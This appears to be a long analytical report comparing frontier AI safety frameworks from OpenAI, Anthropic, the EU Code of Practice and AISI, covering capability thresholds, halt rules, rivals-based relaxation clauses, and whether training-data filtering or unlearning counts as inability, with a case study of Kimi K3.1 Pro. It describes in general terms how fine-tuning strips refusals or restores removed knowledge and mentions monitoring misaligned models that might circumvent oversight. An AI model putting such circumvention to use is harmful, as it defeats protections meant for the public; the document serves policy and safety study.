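| | AI R&D-4: can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | ASL-3 security, and a case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable | No, because the demand concerns theft and the model's own conduct |
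| | AI R&D-5: dramatically speeds up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar case | No, and the security standard did not exist either |
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 | CB-1: known weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Yes, now |
| | CB-2: new weapons | Protections of at least that strength for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers | Yes, now, under Anthropic's own plan |
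| | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Public reports on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | No, because the demand concerns the model's own conduct |
| | Automated research | Security research, logs of all important AI development, alignment tests, better red-teaming and outside review | Not by themselves |
| EU Code of Practice | Any tier the company defines | Acceptable risk, with a safety margin | Yes, at any tier |
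| AISI's example safety case | Any model that would give real help with harm | Added risk below a chosen limit | Yes, at any level |

None of the four bodies of text names a capability that safeguards could never make acceptable. Where the answer is "no", the danger comes from thieves or the model itself, so better filters on the public product would not help. The answer "only once a standard exists" means the company has not yet decided what would be good enough.

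The High level for self-improvement is less demanding than its name suggests. OpenAI defines it as a model that helps its researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra fell below this level. The decision had little practical effect, because Astra already needed the same security controls for its abilities in biology.

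Outsiders can check whether a company has met a threshold's written requirements, and failing to meet them can have legal consequences even if the policy is voluntary. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, a watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments and possibly California's AI safety law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars.

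### Why the same filters pass at one level and fail at the next

Severity explains part of the difference. OpenAI uses High for capabilities that significantly increase an existing kind of risk, and Critical for those that create a new kind "with no ready precedent". It estimates that a Critical biological capability could lead to millions of deaths and that society would have few defences.

In the uplift model from AISI's example safety case, an invented AI model called Heron 2 adds £35 million a year in expected damage with its safeguards on, if a successful attack causes £1 billion of damage. If a successful attack caused £100 billion of damage and everything else, including the red team's results, stayed the same, Heron 2 would add £3.5 billion a year, 70 times its developer's limit.

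Product safeguards also cannot address risks that arise before release, because they take effect only when someone uses the product. A model that can attack well-defended systems without guidance could do damage from a test environment, and a thief could copy it before training ends. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards during development for Critical models, whether or not it plans to release them. Anthropic's policy 2.2 allowed it to keep training with ASL-3 security in place, even if its deployment safeguards were not ready. Without that security or an equivalent stopgap, Anthropic had to pause training of any model at least as capable as the one that required it and, as a last resort, delete the weights.

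The AI-research thresholds concern what happens inside the company. A filter that blocks questions about weapons is irrelevant to a model that helps train its successor. AI R&D-4 therefore called for a written argument about models pursuing their own goals, covering the evidence on their capabilities and alignment, and any monitoring.

Employees are harder to guard against than customers because they run the safeguards. In the change log for policy 2.2, Anthropic explained why it had left sophisticated insiders out of its security standard. It argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, so the few employees who could steal the weights hardly change the risk. This argument is reasonable for amateurs but fails at CBRN-4, where one stolen copy in the hands of a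 state programme would be enough. For models that automate research, Anthropic now recommends that every leading developer have controls that even its chief executive cannot bypass.

### Where inability is the only claim left

A company cannot make a safeguard claim at a level for which it has written no standard. OpenAI's instruction at the Critical level is to "halt further development" until it has specified a standard. Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards needed for CBRN-4 before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold. Until it writes those requirements, each company can keep working on a model only if it has grounds for thinking the model is below the threshold.

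For example, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, and could continue its work partly because the model did not reach Critical. The OpenAI system card reports four new tests of biological design, in which models had to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four. Its best scores on three of them were 0.53, 0.40 and 0.45, against thresholds of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.75.

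The scores look reliable, since OpenAI used unpublished data for most of the tests and included a helpful-only version of the model. The marks are much less well supported. OpenAI calls them preliminary, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts for two of them. If it had set the first mark at 0.50, Astra would have passed it. One such result would not have proved that the model was Critical, but OpenAI would have had to consider stopping work because of a number it admits is hard to choose.

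Anthropic found a way to rely less on inability at AI R&D-4. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6. This report is close to the argument Anthropic would have had to make if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could do this early because policy 2.2 described what AI R&D-4 required, whereas it had no such description for CBRN-4.

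### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI's halt rule had its first real test in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards.

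Eleven days later, a significant number of projects were still on hold, including OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and said in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on what "halt" means. In its defence, OpenAI drew up stricter controls at once and stopped the work that failed to meet them, which is arguably how a halt until a standard exists should work. It also had no formal finding that the model was Critical until 1 September. However, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. Instead, it announced a rewrite on 18 August and released Astra under the 2025 text.

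The September post comes closest to setting out a Critical standard for cybersecurity. It requires safeguards that robustly prevent malicious users from developing attacks on well-protected critical systems, and that rapidly detect and contain dangerous actions by the model itself. It does not specify how well safeguards must perform to meet either requirement.

The threshold changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI began securing its research environments after the Hugging Face breach and made the security stricter for Astra, and it says this work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the developer that has to stop also writes the standard and judges whether it has met it, so a missing standard can hold it back only until it writes one.

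It may need the others soon. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, called the Critical cyber threshold "extremely high". Astra reached that threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published the framework.

### What version 3 put in place of ASL-4

In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic instead dropped the commitment that made its own missing standard necessary. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

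The new-weapons threshold used to concern help for a state programme, under CBRN-4. It now concerns help for a well-funded team with recent PhDs from leading universities, under CB-2, which Anthropic revised in May 2026. A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit, and if the resulting weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19.

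For a model at this level, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to the most likely routes to a new weapon. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or misuse a stolen copy. Meeting that standard would probably require security around the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic says it expects to meet its recommendations for known weapons and for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but it does not say the same about its recommendation for new weapons.

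Anthropic can therefore make a safeguard claim at a level where policy 2.2 offered none. This makes its inability claims about CB-2, such as its uncertain judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1, less decisive than they would have been under the old policy. If one of them fails, Anthropic plans to widen its filters. It would also have to explain in its next Risk Report why the benefits justified the risk, but it would not automatically have to stop.

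Two of the four later updates changed the definition of the AI-research threshold. Version 3.1 specified that doubling the rate of progress means doubling the growth of AI capabilities, which is harder to reach than doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold if AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stays level. This fits the aim of catching a runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could do most of a company's research without crossing the threshold if chips or data had become a bottleneck.

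For misaligned AI, Anthropic says that the argument may at first rely heavily on what the model cannot do, and that as inability becomes harder to show, the developer should add monitoring, restrictions on the model and evidence that it does not tend to deceive people.

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also found fixed lists of future controls too rigid. Critics such as the blog Tech Trenches object to the loss of the commitment to pause, and the objection has merit. CBRN-4 was useful because it would have obliged Anthropic to act when it had much to lose by acting. A "strong argument" for safety is more flexible than a list of controls, but someone has to decide whether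 it is strong enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about this, and says that third parties should ultimately judge. Until they do, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision.

### Lower demands when a rival is careless

OpenAI kept its halt rule but gave itself another way to relax its requirements. Under its marginal-risk clause, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released or developed a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It sets three conditions:

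- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

A looser version, in a footnote to version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a rival was merely about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures and this posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate, but it did not promise to stay more careful than the rival.

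Version 3.4 moves this reasoning from a footnote into the main procedure. If Anthropic considers the risk from the industry high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own share is small, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external oversight body, must also approve the report.

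A numerical example illustrates the case for such clauses. Suppose a rival publishes a model as capable as Heron 2 with no protections. Expected damage rises to £410 million a year, the same as if Heron 2 itself were unprotected. Attackers who already have the rival's model gain nothing from a second one, so filters on Heron 2 prevent no attacks and only inconvenience legitimate users.

But the rival could have said the same if Heron 2 had come out first. Each company could truthfully claim that its own model adds nothing, although the expected damage is £365 million higher than it would be without either model. OpenAI's third condition keeps it from matching a careless rival exactly, but the standard can still sink to just above that of the least careful developer. The clause drew suspicion from the start, and a news article, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’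 AI* (2025), linked it to growing pressure to release models quickly.

Anthropic has also made commitments that become stricter depending on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its AI-research threshold. They may matter soon, because in November 2026 Anthropic said it had met that threshold on the basis of what it expects from future models. It promises to delay development where necessary in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it must match their overall level of protection.

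The situation that seems most likely lies between those two. It is a close race in which at least one company is careless or reveals too little for others to judge. In that case Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider a pause. It admits that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in. Both promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so this uncertainty makes a pause less likely. Under policy 2.2, uncertainty about a model's capability had favoured caution.

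In August, OpenAI held back its largest training run without making the delay conditional on its rivals doing the same. This is some evidence against the view that no company can risk acting alone. But the delay lasted weeks, and a year-long pause would be a much harder test.

### One model behind filters, inside the company and on the open internet

Assume that Heron 2 is past the lower biological threshold in every framework and well below the next one.

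If the company offers Heron 2 only through an interface it controls, with filters on, all the texts allow the release once the evidence is good enough. The company can watch for misuse, repair its filters and withdraw the model. The critique of OpenAI's framework treats biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes in this setting, because small-scale misuse would probably be discovered before anything larger happened. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks, which criminals attempt constantly, than for biology, where an attack might be the first visible sign of misuse.

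If the company keeps Heron 2 for its own staff, the requirements are much lighter. OpenAI's High level in biology requires security controls during development but safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, so employees could use the model without filters. Anthropic's policy since 2024 had required access controls and monitoring for internal use, instead of the intensive red-teaming it required for public products.

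The uplift model suggests why this can be reasonable. Without safeguards, each attempt to misuse Heron 2 adds £36.5 million in expected damage. The earlier example assumed ten attempts a year by the public. Leaving theft aside, if the company expects one attempt by an employee every 100 years, the unfiltered model adds only £365,000 a year in expected damage.

That calculation doesn't hold if the danger comes from the model, because screening employees doesn't limit how often a misaligned model tries to cause harm. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all its tool use, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Staff use was restricted at first.

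Outsiders may learn little about an internal model. Anthropic has to include an internal model in a Risk Report if it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The ability to help with weapons does not trigger this duty, so the company could leave out an internal Heron 2 that was dangerous only in biology. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

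Publishing Heron 2's weights would be the hardest release to defend. No text flatly forbids it, but almost every safeguard depends on the company's control of the model. OpenAI counts a release of weights as a significant change that can require new capability and safeguards reports. Its three claims about malicious users concern monitoring, trust-based access and robustness. Monitoring fails because the company can no longer see what people do with the model. Trust-based access could work for a few vetted recipients, but not for a public download. Robustness is the remaining claim, but anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away.

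Anthropic acknowledged in version 2.2 of its policy that a model might find it "difficult or impossible" to pass the ASL-3 red-teaming requirement after its weights are released. In AISI's uplift model, the attacker would remove the refusals once and then work at full speed, or download a copy from someone who already had. Heron 2's added damage would return to nearly £365 million a year, far above its developer's limit.

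The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to rely on some form of inability claim. It can show that the model is too weak even after hostile training, as the first Heron might be, or that equally capable weights are already public. OpenAI's list of robustness measures includes one other option, erasing the dangerous knowledge from the model before anyone downloads it.

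## Does removing hazardous knowledge count as inability or as a safeguard?

A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering hazardous material from the training data, or remove it from a finished model through further training, which is called unlearning. Both resemble safeguards such as refusal training, because developers use them to make a model safer. But if they work, the model cannot help an attacker even with every restriction lifted, as an inability claim requires.

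Whether removing hazardous knowledge counts as inability or as a safeguard affects how much the developer has to prove. A developer whose model counts as incapable may not need a safeguards report or a long red-teaming exercise. If removal counts as a safeguard, the developer has to test how well it holds up against people who try to undo it.

### How the four bodies of text treat removal

OpenAI lists unlearning and training-data filtering, along with refusal training, among the safeguards that can support a robustness claim. Yet under its procedure, unlearning and data filtering can also become evidence of inability. OpenAI measures capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses, but that version still answers poorly on questions that require the removed knowledge. Removing knowledge therefore lowers the capability score, which a filter on the public product does not affect.

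Under OpenAI's procedure, removing hazardous knowledge can count as inability or as a safeguard, depending on whether it happens before or after the model is found to be over the threshold. Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections, scored 85 against a danger mark of 60. If its developer had filtered the training data and the model had scored 50, the Safety Advisory Group could have concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. Staff would then not have had to write a Safeguards Report, setting a required result for the filtering and showing that the filtering met it. If the developer had found Heron 2 to be over the threshold and used unlearning afterwards, the unlearning would be a safeguard and would need that evidence.

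Treating data filtering as a safeguard is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to stop judging safeguards by capability tests on the protected model. When a developer filters the training data, even the first capability test is run on a model that already has the safeguard.

In the EU Code, Samwald and colleagues list training-data filtering first among their example safety mitigations. Their example is filtering out data that could give a model bad tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached an answer, rather than hazardous knowledge. The list does not mention unlearning but is open-ended. Signatories must describe every mitigation and its limitations to the AI Office, so the office would learn about the filtering even if a signatory relied on a low capability score.

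The Code requires companies to compare the risk with safeguards to the risk from the fully elicited model. This works well for an output filter, which testers can switch off. If hazardous data was filtered out before training, however, testers have no unfiltered model to test unless the company trains a second one. Without that second model, the filtering lowers both risk estimates, and the comparison does not show how much protection the filtering provides.

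Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 called for tests on a version of the model without safety training. A model trained on filtered data has no earlier version that knows more, so testers would measure it as it is, and a low score would count as evidence of inability. Unlearning is harder to classify. If it counts as safety training, testers should use the version from before the unlearning. The policy also required a forecast of later improvement, which would matter more for models with knowledge removed, because their scores could rise quickly if they lack only the missing facts.

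In AISI's cyber template, removing hazardous knowledge would lower a model's score on the proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues' warning about states with private training data applies even more strongly to a model that lacks only the data. In AISI's example safety case for safeguards, removal would reduce the unprotected model's chance of helping an attacker succeed, whereas refusals and bans increase the time the attacker spends on evasion. If removal took away 90% of the extra help Heron 2 gives, the model would add about £37 million a year in expected damage without any filters, close to the £35 million it adds with its safeguards on and below its developer's limit of £50 million.

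*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AISI, the open-source AI group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, tests how well removing hazardous knowledge lasts. It presents resistance to tampering as a step towards an inability safety case for models whose weights stay private, and describes filtering as a useful but breakable safeguard for models anyone can download.

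### Small models that never read the material

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got all the data. For the others, software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to hazardous biology. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, 8.4% of the main training data. A milder version also used a classifier in the last phase of training to let harmless flagged documents back in. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

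O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge that Anthropic also used to check its classifiers. The multiple-choice version is easy to game, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. They showed no measurable loss in subjects other than biology.

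The more important test was whether further training would give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge they lacked. The team trained them on related scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and they remained substantially resistant to acquiring that knowledge. This was more than ten times as much training as the best earlier protections had withstood.

Unlearning and similar methods did much worse. According to O'Brien and colleagues, at most several hundred steps of further training can consistently undo existing techniques. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. It quickly stopped working even after further training on harmless, unrelated text. The same training had no effect on the filtered models. This is probably because training a finished model usually makes only shallow changes and leaves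 the knowledge in place.

The amount of training needed to restore the knowledge seems a better basis for classifying removal than the order in which a company completes its paperwork. If a model relearns the knowledge far faster than a model that never had it could learn it, the unlearning never removed the capability, and the developer should test it as a safeguard. If relearning takes about as much training as teaching the subject from scratch, the developer has a much stronger case for inability.

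O'Brien and colleagues point out that even 10,000 steps is not a large amount, since someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle would be getting good training material. WMDP, which is only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make, and they estimate that a suitable training set could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The novice in AISI's example safety case has less than $30,000, so the training set could use up the whole budget. But if the weights are public, one better-funded person could restore the knowledge and share the resulting model, and the novice would pay nothing.

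The experiment also used small models, which could answer single questions but had not been trained to follow instructions or work as agents. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from others it knows, and these results can't be used to estimate how often. O'Brien and colleagues therefore call for studies at larger scales.

They also tried adding false information about the hazardous topics to the training data. In a 2025 proof of concept, Anthropic's alignment team had shown that training on invented documents could change a model's beliefs. At this larger scale the approach failed, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The documents may have improved the models' guesses by exposing them to more biology in general.

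By August 2025 several leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much filtering, rather than the model's limits, explains a low score on a weapons-related test.

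### When someone supplies the missing facts

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard alone but trivial with a short scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination they tried withstood an attack that also included further training.

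How serious this is depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the information, the attacker could use the tool directly and gains little from the model. That is a fair argument when the text contains the answer. But a weapons project also requires someone to judge which sources are right, combine them and work out why an attempt failed. A more capable model might do this well with facts it had only just read. The experiment did not test such tasks.

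OpenAI's framework and the EU Code both call for testing with tools, so an inability claim must rest on the model's score with tools switched on. If the filtered Heron 2 scored 50 without tools but 75 with a search tool, its developer could not claim inability under either text.

The same problem can arise after release. OpenAI reassesses a model after significant changes. Adding search could be a significant change for a filtered model, even if it would hardly matter for a model that already knew the material. OpenAI also says that models it fine-tunes or distils from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless it has reason to believe they have become significantly more capable. That default is riskier for a filtered model, because fine-tuning it on medical research might restore some of the knowledge that filtering removed.

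### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hacking score

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before publishing the weights. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed this material from its data for mid-training, a later phase of training, and from its reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general programming.

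Moonshot compared the resulting model with a version that kept the material, using an internal test built on recently discovered flaws in widely used software. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a rival model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the hacking material left in | 90.5% |

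Removing the hazardous knowledge doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the model's improvement over Kimi K3.

One reason may be that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot kept. kv.by reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software agents, rose from 13% for Kimi K3 to 65.7%. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. A skill that a model can learn from ordinary code is probably also hard to filter out. Moonshot might have achieved a larger drop by also filtering earlier phases of training, but the biology results are not good evidence that it would have.

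A fall from 90.5% to 81% could support an inability claim only if the danger threshold lay between the two scores, and a developer that left a safety margin would need a much larger gap. Under AISI's template, Moonshot would have to show that 81% was below the pass mark for an apprentice. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice, which is close to what this test measures. OpenAI would also fine-tune the model before scoring it, because the weights are public. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes that the licence allows anyone to modify and fine-tune the model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set thresholds for weapons and AI research rather than hacking, but by its standard Moonshot would have to show that realistic attackers could not get useful results.

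The EU Code of Practice fits best because it would let Moonshot present the filtering as one mitigation among several. Unlike most developers of filtered models, Moonshot also tested a version with the material left in, and comparing the two would show how little protection the filtering gives. If Heron 2's added damage fell in the same proportion as Kimi's score, it would drop from £365 million a year to £327 million, still more than six times the limit set by Heron 2's developer.

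Moonshot makes a narrower claim. It aims not to release open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This is a comparative inability claim, and the scores give it some support. The model scored above DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash before the removal and below it afterward. Metro Libre also reports that Moonshot considers the model weaker at hacking than the most advanced proprietary models.

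The comparison with proprietary models leaves out the protections around them. An attacker has to get past refusals, classifiers and account bans to use Claude or GPT, but not to use a downloaded copy of Kimi. A slightly weaker model without those obstacles may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one with them.

Comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with models people could already download is more relevant, and makes it look worse. NIST, the US standards institute, found that the earlier Kimi K3 was already better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which in June 2026 had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro solves more than twice as many of Moonshot's tasks as Kimi K3 did. AISI has called the growing cyber capabilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

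### What each approach leaves exposed

Removal and ordinary safeguards fail in different places, so a developer may want both.

| Situation | Refusals and filters | Unlearning | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or downloads the weights | The filters are gone, and further training can remove the refusals | Further training can quickly restore the knowledge | Restoring the knowledge takes much more training and good data |
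| A user supplies the missing facts | Filters can still block the conversation | Some methods still hold | The model can use them |
| A vetted user needs the capability | The company switches the filter off | The company offers the earlier version | The company supplies documents or trains another model |
| The developer blocked too much | It can adjust the filter | It can repeat the unlearning | It may have to train again from the start |

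The best argument for filtering the data is that it would still reduce harm if the model were stolen. If filtering removed 90% of the extra help Heron 2 provides, a stolen copy would add about £37 million a year in expected damage instead of £365 million, until someone restored the knowledge.

Unlearning could make theft more likely if a company trusts it too much. If testers skip fine-tuning because the weights will stay private, an unlearned model might score below OpenAI's High threshold, and OpenAI would not have to apply High-level security for that risk. A thief would then face weaker security and could soon recover the knowledge through fine-tuning. Testers can avoid this by assuming that an attacker might obtain the weights even if the company doesn't plan to release them.

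A company that filters hazardous knowledge out of a model still needs a safeguard claim if it gives trusted users access to that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep hazardous but useful information in a separate database and connect the model to it only for those users. Filtered models can still use hazardous information they are given, and this weakness would become useful here, because a vaccine researcher could get full help from a model that knows nothing dangerous by itself. The safeguard claim would have to cover who can use the database and how well it resists theft. If the company instead trained a second, unfiltered model for trusted users, it would have to guard that model's weights as though it had never filtered anything.

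How much everyone else loses is harder to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found only minor effects on school and university biology, but they left out virology and medical genomics, where legitimate researchers would lose the most, because those subjects overlap so much with the hazardous material. Samwald and colleagues encourage methods that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities, and acknowledge that this precision takes more technical effort.

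Users may also find missing knowledge harder to notice than a blocked question. When a classifier blocks a question, the developer can tell the user and pass the question to another model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. A model with a gap in its knowledge may give a confident wrong answer, and a clinician or student may not realise that the developer removed the relevant material. Moonshot's removal similarly disadvantages defenders. The company argues that open models help more organisations find and fix flaws in their own software, including old systems that receive little attention, but the model it gives them now misses more of those flaws.
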